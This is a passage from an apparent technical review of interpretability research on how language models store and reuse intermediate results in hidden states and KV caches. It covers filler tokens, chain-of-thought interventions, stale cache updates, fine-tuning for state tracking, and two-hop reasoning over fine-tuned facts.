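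The model's states at the dots contained intermediate results. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for example, a model has to retrieve 74 and 6 and then sum them. In DeepSeek, the first number was typically readable at early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing.

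To test whether the model used these states, Brauer and colleagues replaced the saved keys and values at the dots with those from another question. In questions that added a given number to one fact, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In questions with two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler, while replacing the other 41 had much less effect. The stored numbers therefore influenced the answer but seldom determined it alone.

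This is storage inside the network, and it differs from a written step in what returns to the first layer:

| | Dots | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the next token | The same dot, whatever the result | The result itself |
| Where later tokens can use the result | Only above the layer that produced it | In every layer |
| Number of steps that can depend on each other | Limited by the number of layers | Limited by the length of the text |
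| Where DeepSeek V3's intermediate values appeared | Across the dots, from lower to higher layers | Just before the model wrote each one |

As with Greenblatt's filler, the model gains positions but no layers. The last row fits this account, since without filler the values appeared in the same order across layers, all at the answer position. That row comes from a visual comparison on the systems of equations and is not presented as proof that the two algorithms differ.

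### How much of an ordinary chain matters?

The simplest evidence that a chain of thought helps is that models answer more accurately when they write one. The comparison requires that the model write no reasoning when it answers directly. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open-weight models wrote long answers a third of the time even when told to show no working. For the most accurate of the 36 models tested, a chain of thought added only 2.7 points over the direct answer when the researchers just asked for one. It added 16.0 points when they began the direct answer for the model and cut it off after a few words.

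A gain in accuracy also doesn't show which parts of the chain the model uses. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) patched the states of chain tokens in Phi, Qwen and DialoGPT models and compared the damage with that caused by control patches. Answers often depended only weakly on the chain, especially in question answering. In some arithmetic and logic problems, the dependence was concentrated in a few layers.

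*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) suggests that much of the later text may explain a decision the model has already made. *VERS* (2026) tested what a reasoning model gains by continuing after its answer settles, defined as four checks in a row giving the same answer. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue. Ending the reasoning there but letting the model write a normal reply lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, so writing the reply recovered most of the loss. Further reasoning added less overall, but it added 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong.

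The hidden state from a single chain token can also be enough to produce the right answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) patched states from chains on school math problems, one at a time, into runs of the same problem that asked for a direct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of problems, compared with 8.7% for direct answers and 84.6% for chains. The 99.5% is easy to misread, because each problem had many possible patches and a typical one succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time.

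The successful patches may have restored step-by-step working, with the model then solving the problem again. They probably didn't work mainly by delivering stored results. Patches from verbs succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 19% for patches from the results of calculations, and patches from early tokens did better than those from late ones. Patches from words also led the model to write out correct reasoning more often. Random vectors of the same size still gave the right answer in 20.7% of the cases where the original patch had worked.

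### Correcting a step or ignoring it

If a model reads its own chain, a false step should mislead it unless the model notices the error. Suppose someone changes "B=5" to "B=7" in the chain for "A=1+B, B=2+3":

| Response | How the chain continues | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the false step | A=1+7 | 8 |
| Corrects it | Says that 2+3 is 5, then A=1+5 | 6 |
| Ignores it | A=1+5, with no mention of the 7 | 6 |

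We cannot tell the last two cases apart by the final answer alone. A model that corrects the step has read the 7 and checked it against the question, while a model that ignores the step may have worked out B again or may never have used the written value.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the chains of nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved. They added wrong steps, false facts or irrelevant text, among other changes, and let each model continue eight times. A model counted as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right. After changes about 30% of the way through, the rate was 65% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 94% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and 99% for QwQ-32B. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps.

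These rates combine cases where the model corrected the inserted text with cases where it ignored it. Two examples from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version show the difference. In the first, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model corrected it, writing "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returning to the equation in the problem. In the second, they inserted a passage about slavery and the American Constitution. The model remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number and moved on. There was no false value to correct, so this recovery is little evidence of whether the model uses its written results.

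Irrelevant text also lengthened the reasoning chains by at least 53% in every model, while a wrong step lengthened them by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models.

Recovery from a change depended mainly on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued a chain from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smaller model recovered in only 67% when it continued one from QwQ-32B. Expressions of doubt seemed to help. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the earlier reasoning without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Adding the word "Wait" after a change usually raised recovery, by a few percentage points for most changes and by about 20 for unrelated reasoning inserted early in logic problems.

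A model can correct a step without realizing that someone else wrote it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect changes to their chains of thought and struggled to say what had changed. A model may therefore treat an inserted error as its own mistake.

High recovery rates show that reasoning models can often return to the question when a written step is wrong, but not that they do so when the chain is intact. The models expressed more doubt immediately after the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences, so the changes themselves probably prompted extra checking. An intervention in a study of three-digit addition similarly shifted the mechanism being tested.

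## What happens to stored results when the facts behind them change?

Suppose a model has already read the story about Ana when someone corrects "Lyon" to "Madrid". If the model works out the country only when it answers, it will read "Madrid" and answer "Spain". But it may have derived "France" while reading and stored it at a later token, such as the end of the sentence. Correcting the city doesn't change that token's state, so the model may still answer "France". (A result stored at "Lyon" itself would change along with the city.)

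The test works only if the later states stay as they were. Software can ensure this by replacing only the corrected words' entries in the KV cache. Engineers would like to do this anyway, because reprocessing a long text after every small correction is slow. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes two ways in which an outdated passage can still affect an answer. New tokens can attend to the passage itself, or to later tokens whose states the model computed with the passage in context. The paper reports that removing only the passage's own entries can fail completely, since those later states remain. In all these experiments, the changed fact is in the text, not in the model's weights.

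### A new role and an old decision

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested this with instructions for a customer-support assistant. The prompt gives the customer's account role as "verified_admin", and a later rule requires the assistant to carry out requests from verified admins but escalate any refund request from a "suspended_user". After the model had processed the whole prompt, Li changed the role to "suspended_user" using different kinds of edit. Li scored each kind by how far it shifted the decision, from 0 (the old decision stands) to 1 (the same shift as reprocessing the entire prompt).

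Replacing only the saved entries for the role scored −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B and close to 0 in most of the other models, while recomputing everything after the role scored 1.0. The decision therefore depended almost entirely on the states computed after the role. A fact's own entries mattered more in some settings. For example, replacing them alone scored 0.55 in Llama-3.1-70B when the changed fact was part of a document about the user.

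Li tested whether the later states held only a copy of the role, with the model making its decision at the end, by keeping the role the same and changing one word in the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transplanting the states after that word reversed the model's decision almost completely (0.998 to 1.009), while transplanting the state of the changed word alone did nothing. A copy of the role cannot explain this, because the role never changed. The later states could still have held a copy of the changed word, which the model then compared with the role at the last token. However, there is some evidence that the model had already combined the two, because a probe could read the correct decision from a later token about 12 layers before the answer settled at the last token.

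Writing out its reasoning let the model avoid repeating the old decision. When only the role's entries were replaced, Qwen3-8B scored 0.00 if it answered directly and 1.00 if it reasoned first. The stale states were present in both cases, but reasoning let the model read the corrected role and apply the rule again. In one recorded example, this took 926 tokens of reasoning, compared with 249 when the model had processed the new role from the start.

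### A value whose source is gone

A later state can supply a value even when nothing still visible to the model gives that value. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) gave models event logs in which one event set register S to "online" and a later event said only that "M mirrors S". After the model had processed both events, they removed the first event's stored entries and asked for the state of M. They repeated the run with S set to "offline".

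In Qwen3-8B, the two answers differed in 99 scorable pairs, and all 99 followed the missing event. In a repeat with 256 pairs, the answers differed in 131, so the missing event made no difference in the other 125.

Across 16 phrasings, whether Qwen3-8B used the stored value depended on the wording. It recovered the value 94% of the time with "was made consistent with" but only 52% of the time, about chance, with "was written from", although it handled both correctly when the source was in view. A probe could read the value from the second event with 99% to 100% accuracy for every phrasing. So a model that stops giving the old answer may still hold a stale state that it doesn't use.

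An explicit correction can override such a state. When Cai and Cai added a later event that set a new value, the model gave the new value in all 96 cases. Li likewise found that adding a line with the new role near the end of the prompt corrected the decision.

### Four ways to update a history

The old fact is sometimes still needed. For example, a user may ask for the original deadline after it has moved. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore tested questions about both current and past facts after several kinds of update.

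| Operation | Access to the old record | States of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the record | The question and answer cannot attend to it | Unchanged |
| Hide only the old value | They can attend to the rest of the record | Unchanged |
| Hide the record and rebuild later states | None | Computed again without the record, at the same positions |
| Hide the record and compact the cache | None | Same content, with positions shifted to close the gap |

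One of their invented histories concerns the comic-book character Abe Sapien. It contains these records, with the update at the end:

- Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien.
- Mike Mignola works for Dark Horse Comics.
- Andrew Stanton works for Pixar.
- Update: Andrew Stanton created Abe Sapien.

The question is who employs the creator of Abe Sapien. The current answer is Pixar, but according to the earlier records it is Dark Horse Comics. Hiding the first record leaves Dark Horse Comics in the text, but no visible record connects Abe Sapien to Mignola. A model that recomputes everything from the visible text therefore could not follow the old chain to Dark Horse Comics.

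Zhou and colleagues built 600 such cases with chains of two to four steps. Each case has one question about the past and one about the present, and the table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| | Qwen3-4B: past | Qwen3-4B: present | Llama-3.2-3B: past | Llama-3.2-3B: present | Qwen3-32B: past | Qwen3-32B: present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 88.2 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 46.0 | 97.0 | 82.0 |
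| Old record hidden | 74.0 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 66.3 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Hidden, cache compacted | 74.0 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Hidden, later states rebuilt | 32.7 | 93.7 | 60.3 | 69.7 | 44.8 | 95.7 |

The models still answered most questions about the past correctly when the old record was hidden. Rebuilding the later states lowered accuracy on these questions by 19.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Rebuilding did not change the visible text or the positions of its tokens, so the lost answers must have depended on information from the hidden record that was stored in the later states. Compacting the cache moved those states without changing their content, and accuracy on questions about the past changed by only −0.2 to +1.2 points.

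The models were not simply recalling the old facts from training. With the old record hidden, each model correctly answered 72% to 80% of the questions about the past that it got wrong when given no history. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the record and reprocessed the text, accuracy on these questions fell to between 32% and 57%.

### What the later states keep

The later states seem to hold a relation more often than the answer itself. In 520 of the 600 cases, the name that answers the question about the past was still somewhere in the visible text. With the old record hidden, the models answered 84% to 93% of these correctly. In the other 80 cases, the name appeared only in hidden records, and accuracy fell to between 6% and 25%. So a later state could often help the model find a name such as "Dark Horse Comics" in the visible text, but could seldom supply the name when it was hidden.

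This doesn't establish that any state contains the full link from Abe Sapien to Mignola. The states at the update may record only that Stanton replaced someone, which in the example would be enough for the model to rule out Pixar and choose the other company. The models' errors are compatible with this. After deletion and reprocessing, Qwen3-4B answered questions about the past with the current value in 41% of cases, compared with 10% when the record was only hidden. Once the old creator is deleted, nothing in the remaining text shows that Stanton replaced anyone.

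Recomputing only some positions gives a rough idea of where the information is. Recomputing the first 30% of the positions that follow the hidden record changed accuracy on the past by −3.3 to +1.3 points, while recomputing a random 30% lowered it by 4.5 to 7.2 points. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in later positions, where the updates are.

The same kind of information can hurt answers about the present. A stored state that still links Abe Sapien to Mignola supports the answer Dark Horse Comics when the right answer is Pixar. Rebuilding the states removes that support and raised accuracy on current questions by 7.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 11.5 in Qwen3-32B. Llama's gain of 3.3 points could be chance. However, when Zhou and colleagues deleted the old records and reprocessed the text, the cases that lost a correct answer about the past were no more likely than the others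 to gain one about the present. Different states may therefore be responsible for the two effects.

### When an update still needs the old record

An outdated record can contain details that remain valid. In another task, the history includes a duration of 12 hours, followed by a change to 18 and an instruction to use the earlier unit. Hiding the first record hides "hours" along with "12". In all eight models, this strengthened the preference for the new value over the old one, but six gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit, and the two Gemma models often gave the right answer and then failed to stop. Hiding only the number preserved all 60 answers in every model.

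Later states also retained information about the unit. Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer in 36 of 60 cases with the whole record hidden, in 40 after compaction, and in 3 after deletion and reprocessing. Each attribute always had the same unit, so the model could sometimes have guessed it, but it could have guessed equally well after deletion.

### When the old conclusion is in the text

The stored conclusion can also be a written note. Zhou and colleagues made 50 histories with a rule that assigns a route to each of two zones. Each history gave a starting zone, a note stating the route that followed from it, and then a new zone. The model had to give the current route, which no longer matched the note.

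Llama-3.1-70B answered 18 of the 50 questions correctly with everything visible. This rose to 46 when the old zone was hidden and to 50 when the outdated note was hidden too. When an irrelevant note replaced the outdated one, the model answered 49 correctly with everything visible, so the old conclusion had misled it. It also answered all 50 correctly when the old zone was hidden and the states after it were recomputed, even though the outdated note stayed in the text. Hiding the note and recomputing the states affect several paths at once, so Zhou and colleagues do not claim to have located the obsolete value.

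In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, hiding the old zone didn't help, while hiding the note raised accuracy from 24% to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two routes. Six other models answered every current question correctly in every condition, so there were no errors to repair and the test cannot show whether they also held stale states.

### Old reasoning about a new image

Models that take images as well as text can also reuse an old conclusion, in this case one they wrote themselves. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such models on pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. A model first reasoned about one image. The researchers then gave it the other image with its old reasoning and prompted it to check the image again. They used only pairs where the model could answer correctly for each image on its own.

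In one analysis pooled over all 16 models, 59.05% of the answers matched only the new image and 34.09% matched only the old one. Fan and colleagues call these answers "recovered" and "active-stale", respectively, based on the outputs rather than the models' internal states. The old image was no longer in the input, and the model processed its old reasoning with the new image already in context, so any influence from the old image came through the text of that reasoning. This is behavioral evidence about how text in the context affects answers, whereas the cache experiments kept the visible text fixed and changed only the states.

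The old reasoning's influence came mainly from the parts that described the old image and drew conclusions from it. Deleting these parts raised the rate of current answers by 43.76 points and lowered the rate of old answers by 62.58 points, compared with deleting the same amount of other text. Deleting the stated final answer had little effect on average, so the models seem to have reused the old premises more than the old answer.

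The old reasoning could still influence models after they had reached the correct answer. Fan and colleagues took responses that had reached the new answer and deleted the passages containing the new evidence, but left the new image in place. When the models continued from there, they gave the old answer in 69.01% of cases, up from 9.81% with those passages intact. Without the old reasoning in context, the same deletion raised the rate only from 1.34% to 7.17%.

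To stop the models from reusing their old reasoning, Fan and colleagues asked the question again and blocked both the new question and the new response from attending to that reasoning. If they had blocked only the response, the old reasoning could still have reached it through the question's states. Across five Qwen models, answers matching the old image fell from 39.22% to 3.67%, and answers matching the current image rose from 35.28% to 53.61%. Answers matching neither image also rose, from about 26% to about 43%, so a model that can no longer reuse its old reasoning may still fail to work out the new answer.

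## Can training make a model keep and use a running state?

In the box stories, models with only general training seemed to gather the relevant phrases when the question arrived, instead of updating a record as they read. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining may not encourage a model to learn information that its current task doesn't need. Fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of a chosen task, can encourage this, for example by rewarding the model for writing out every state or only for the final answer.

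### A state that depends on the order of moves

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Mistral-7B on a system with eight states. Each problem lists a few moves. The model writes the state after every move, and then the final state. The states follow the rule

$$s_t = m_t s_{t-1}$$

where $m_t$ is the move at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state after it. The product is a kind of multiplication in which the order matters. In one of the two systems that the Stanford researchers used, the quaternions, the states are 1, $i$, $j$ and $k$, each with a plus or minus sign. Here $i \cdot j = k$ but $j \cdot i = -k$, and $i \cdot k = -j$.

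Each state has a visible coordinate, which is the symbol without its sign, and a hidden bit, which is the sign. A model can find the visible coordinate by counting the moves of each type, but the hidden bit also depends on the order of the moves. For example, applying $i$ and then $j$ leads to $-k$, while applying $j$ and then $i$ leads to $+k$.

| Step | Move | State | State if someone changes the sign at step 2 |
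|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| 1 | $i$ | $+i$ | $+i$ |
| 2 | $j$ | $j \cdot i = -k$ | $+k$ |
| 3 | $i$ | $i \cdot (-k) = +j$ | $i \cdot k = -j$ |

The models received arbitrary letters instead of these symbols, with separate tokens for the visible coordinate and the hidden bit. The second system consists of the eight rotations and reflections of a square. It has the same visible coordinate but a different rule for updating the hidden bit.

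### Changing the bit but not the text

The test is based on the last column of the table. Shih and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Qwen model a correct list of states up to some step, such as $-k$ at step 2. They left the written minus sign unchanged but edited the model's internal state at that token, at layer 12 of 28. The edit added the average difference between states with a plus and states with a minus, within 16 directions of a 3,584-dimensional space. The model should next write $-j$ if it computes from the edited value, and $+j$ if it reads the original token by another path or works the state out again from the moves.

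The model followed the edited value in 80% of cases with the quaternions and 91% with the square. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions outside the chosen 16, produced that result only about 2% of the time.

Since the hidden bit has only two values, an edit could also succeed by pushing the model toward one letter regardless of the next move. To check for this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state but changed the next move to one that should give the opposite bit. The model's answer changed to match. Answers fit the actual move more often than the other move, by 57 percentage points with the quaternions and 68 with the square.

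The edited state might also have already contained the next answer. To test this, the researchers ran another control, inserting a state from a real problem whose next bit was the opposite of the one the current move required. The model gave the bit required by the current move in 80% of quaternion problems and 90% of square problems, and the other problem's next bit in the rest. Like He and Wu's three-answer test, this result is evidence that the state did more than relay a finished answer.

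The fine-tuned Mistral model followed the edited value in 93% and 94% of cases, and in the two controls its preference for the predicted answer was between 84 and 89 points.

These tests used correct states supplied by the researchers. When Qwen wrote the states itself, Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit, which were 46% of the quaternion runs and 77% of the square runs. The next state followed the edit in 66% of the remaining quaternion runs, below the researchers' preset 70% threshold, and in 90% of the remaining square runs. The final answer followed the edited branch in 72% and 85% of cases, respectively. After the first altered step, the new value was also in the text, so the later steps mainly show that the model continued from what it had written and seldom went back to the moves to correct it.

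The model therefore uses the stored bit, but it may have another way to get that information. In the quaternion model, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the current hidden bit to the position that writes the next one, removed 94% of the edit's effect. Yet Shih and colleagues report that about 80% of unedited steps were still correct with that connection blocked. If the connection were the only source of the bit, the model would have had to guess, and about half of the steps would have been correct. With the square, the researchers had to block four connections to remove 69% of the effect.

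### What the written states taught

Shih and colleagues compared three versions of each model to find out which part of the training mattered. The first had no fine-tuning. The second was trained on move sequences and final answers, without the intermediate states. The third was trained on the same sequences and answers, but learned to write every state. The table gives the results for the quaternions first and the square second.

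| Training | Next hidden bit readable in Qwen | Qwen follows the edit | Mistral follows the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 54% / 75% | Chance | 50% / 54% |
| Final answers only | 52% / 76% | Chance | 51% / 44% |
| Every state | 97% / 96% | 80% / 91% | 93% / 94% |

A probe could read the current hidden bit perfectly in every version because that bit was a written token. The next bit is more informative because the model has to compute it. With the quaternions, the next bit was barely readable until the model learned to write every state, so the training seems to have created the update. With the square, a probe could already read the next bit in three quarters of cases. Shih and colleagues describe that result as turning an existing partial readout into a state the model uses, rather than creating one from nothing.

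A result of 50% means that the model was guessing the next bit with or without the edit. A model that computed the next state correctly but ignored the edit would follow the edited value close to 0% of the time, as the fully trained model did with random edits. So the comparison shows that writing the states taught the models to carry out the update. It cannot show how a model trained only on final answers reaches those answers, because that model never learned to continue a list of states.

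A smaller model also needed frequent examples of the current state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on transcripts of Python sessions in which 64 commands rearranged five items. The transcripts showed the current arrangement at intervals, and the model rapidly lost the ability to track the arrangement as those intervals grew longer.

### Choosing between two tracking algorithms

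Training that rewards every state still doesn't determine how the model computes those states. Li and colleagues' permutation models learned either the associative algorithm, which merges moves in a tree, or the parity-associative algorithm, which first computes whether the total rearrangement is odd or even. Li and colleagues tried to influence which algorithm the models learned by first training them on other tasks.

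| Before training on permutations | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra, GPT-2 | Roughly an even split |
| Nothing extra, Pythia | Usually associative if pretrained on ordinary text, usually parity-associative if trained from scratch |
| Next-token prediction on patterned documents, models trained from scratch | Always associative |
| Next-token prediction on random documents | No change in the split |
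| Predicting only whether the result is odd or even | Parity-associative, even in pretrained Pythia models |

The patterned documents contained only the names of the six arrangements of three objects. Each document mixed four "topics", and each topic made some arrangements more common than others. No document required any tracking, yet training on them determined which tracking algorithm the models later learned. The random documents used the same vocabulary and had no such effect, so the statistical pattern must have mattered. It is unclear why the pattern favors the tree algorithm.

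The effect of the parity task is easier to understand, because the model starts the second stage having already learned half of the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues got the same outcome by adding a penalty during training whenever a classifier could not read the parity from an early layer. Gradually lengthening the training sequences from 10 moves to 100 had no clear effect on which algorithm the models learned. Of five GPT-2 models, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

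In these experiments, Li and colleagues identified each model's algorithm from its errors on sequences of different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without repeating the full probing and patching for every model. This shortcut is reasonable because the error patterns agreed with the internal evidence in the models they had examined fully, but it is less direct than testing the states themselves.

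### When the mechanism is already there

An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), found that fine-tuning can improve tracking without building a new mechanism. It compared Llama-7B with versions fine-tuned on user conversations or arithmetic. The task listed the contents of seven boxes and asked about one. Nothing moved between boxes, so the models had to look up a fact but not update one.

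The researchers found 72 attention heads in the original model that could do the task when every other head's output was replaced by its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
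| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Random sets of heads scored 0% to 1%. The arithmetic models had larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original heads. The heads did the same jobs as before. Some passed on the position of the right object, and others fetched the object from that position.

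Copying the output of the fetching heads from a Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic into the original Llama raised the original's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. The original model could use the improved signals with its weights unchanged, which is strong evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Arithmetic training had made an existing lookup more accurate and brought more heads into it.

How much of a mechanism survives training may depend on which weights the training can change. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about family relations, such as "Gregory is Stella's son. Gregory has a son called Jim", and asked how two of the people were related. The model must combine more relations when the chain between the two people is longer. They decoded the last token at each layer to see when the answer appeared.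 They also changed one relation in a story and restored the original state at one token and layer to see when information about that relation moved to other tokens.

Before fine-tuning, there was limited evidence that harder stories used more layers. In some of the larger Phi, Qwen and Llama models, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Across models, information about a relation generally left its own token at an earlier layer when the chain was longer.

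Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories of up to ten relations, scoring only the final answer. One group used LoRA on the attention weights alone, and the other changed every weight. Both groups learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on, but they differed in other ways:

| | LoRA on attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| When the answer appears | At similar layers for short and long chains | Later for long chains, especially in larger models |
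| Layers that move information between tokens | About as many as before | Many more |
| Stories of 11 to 15 relations | Still solved | Accuracy falls |
| General ability to model language | Kept | Lost |

In both groups, information about earlier relations moved into later words of the story before the question, which the researchers call speculative integration. A model that keeps a running record would also do this, but the patches show only that later words carried information that affected the answer. A later word might hold a combined relation such as "grandson", or just a copy of the earlier "son" for a later layer to combine.

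These models learned from final answers alone, so a model does not always need written states to use intermediate tokens. Pretraining had probably taught them much about how family relations combine, whereas the quaternion rule was new to Shih and colleagues' models.

Retraining every weight made the models use more layers, but the process they learned worked only for chains of the lengths seen in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that such a model may have learned to use its full depth on the training stories, leaving no spare layers for longer ones. The LoRA models kept more of the original network's organization and handled longer chains better.

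Training can also reverse the effect of a state that was present from early on. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested models of three sizes, from 160 million to 1 billion parameters, on a task in which an event's end year must be later than its starting year. At several points in training, the researchers replaced the state at the starting year with one from a prompt that gave a different year. After 1,000 steps, this raised the score by 0.08 to 0.32, but by the end of training it lowered the score by 0.67 to 0.74. The state had at first made the models do worse, perhaps because they tended to repeat the year, but they later depended on it to answer correctly. A patching result from one stage of training may therefore be wrong for another.

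### Training a model to stop writing its steps

Training can also remove written states. Tsilivis and colleagues gradually deleted them until small transformers had to answer immediately. A model trained this way may learn to track the state internally, or it may find a method that doesn't need the state.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers, gradually deleting the written intermediate steps during training. The model reached 100% accuracy, and they found evidence that it had learned to do these steps internally. The same network trained only on questions and answers stayed below 1%, as did one with 12 layers.

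The difficulty lies in the middle digits of the product, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, for example, the model needs these sums for the last three digits:

| Digit of the answer | Products of digits | Carry | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 4×8 = 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Tens | 4×7 + 3×8 = 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 = 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 |

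In the successful model, first-layer heads at various earlier tokens attended to pairs of digits, so the states at those tokens could hold the products of those digits. When the model wrote the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attended to the tokens with the products it needed. In this example, 2×8 would be at the "8" of the second number, and 3×7 and 4×6 at its "6". Bai and colleagues call this caching and retrieving. The running sum was also much easier to read from this model than from the failed one.

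The attention patterns and probes fit this account closely, but Bai and colleagues did not test whether replacing a stored product with another changed the answer accordingly. Their best additional evidence comes from adding a penalty to the ordinary question-and-answer training for states from which a linear probe could not predict the running sum. This penalty was enough for the network to learn to multiply, including the middle digits, without training on written steps. Similarly, the parity penalty of Li and colleagues pushed models toward one tracking algorithm.

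Two theoretical results on a simpler task show why deleting written steps can have different outcomes. In the parity task, the model receives a long list of bits and must say whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. Learning this from answers alone is extremely hard for standard training methods, but written intermediate parities make it manageable.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) arranged the steps as a tree in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. With eight secret bits, the model first writes the parity of each of four pairs, then of two groups of four, and then of all eight. All of these results are visible at the start of training. The second stage hides the four pair results, and the third also hides the two results for groups of four. Huang and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with one layer per level of the tree learns the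 task from this training. Each layer takes over one level and stores its results at blank positions in the text. The training moves the steps inside the network, but their results are still stored, and the next layer needs them.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved a similar theorem with a different outcome. Their chain gives the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, and so on, and training removes these steps one at a time from the beginning. By the end of training, the simplified one-layer transformer adds up the secret bits in one go and checks whether the total is odd. It no longer computes intermediate results, such as the parities of the first two or three bits, at any point.

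The two networks end up different largely because of what a single layer can compute in each. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the fixed feed-forward function combines only two bits at a time, and each position can attend only to lower levels of the tree. In the other model, the fixed function can compute whether any total is odd or even. A network has to keep storing an intermediate result if it cannot compute past that step in one operation. Both proofs build much of the solution into the network, so they show what gradual deletion can produce under favorable conditions, not what it does in a large language model.

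In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, networks trained to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by $n$ were also less likely to find a shortcut when $n$ was prime. Finding one was harder for 11 and 13 than for 14, 15 and 16. A network can find a remainder after division by 15 by finding the remainders for 3 and 5 separately, but 13 cannot be split up like this. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that smaller networks are enough when $n$ splits into small factors, and conjecture that this makes those tasks easier to learn.

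In two training runs that Tsilivis and colleagues followed closely, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input fell progressively as training removed more of the written steps. They also trained transformers on a mixture of full, shortened and missing chains of steps, with a hint in each prompt about how long the answer should be. A single model trained this way, however, could learn both to answer at once and to write out every state, depending on the hint.

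## Do facts added by fine-tuning become reusable in longer reasoning?

A model fine-tuned on the invented fact that gelato was created in Portugal can name Portugal as gelato's country of origin, yet answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. Shi (2026) recorded this answer from Qwen2.5-7B in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes the same failure with entirely made-up facts. Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned pairs of facts from separate training texts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also saw solved two-step questions about 450 other couples. Afterwards, they recalled each fact perfectly and did well on two-step questions if they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance if they couldn't.

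Llama did somewhat better when only the first fact was new. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the familiar ones needed for the second step, but answered only about 20% of the two-step questions.

Facts from pretraining are a fair comparison, and models don't combine those reliably either. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models with reasoning switched off correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions about facts they knew, and at least 94% when the prompt supplied the facts.

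### Naming Portugal and looking up its capital

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggests that the bridge entity has to play two roles. When a model learns where gelato comes from, training rewards it for producing the word "Portugal", which can be called the answer form. To then find the capital, the model needs a state that works as the input to another lookup. This can be called the reading form, since it is the state a model has after reading "Portugal" in a text, and it may differ from the answer form.

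Shi tested this idea in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 213 questions in which a new fact leads to a fact the model already knows. After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts and knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, but they answered only 30% of the two-step questions. Many of the wrong answers named the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step. For example, a model answered "England" when asked for the head of state of the country where a band originated. Other wrong answers followed from the old fact.

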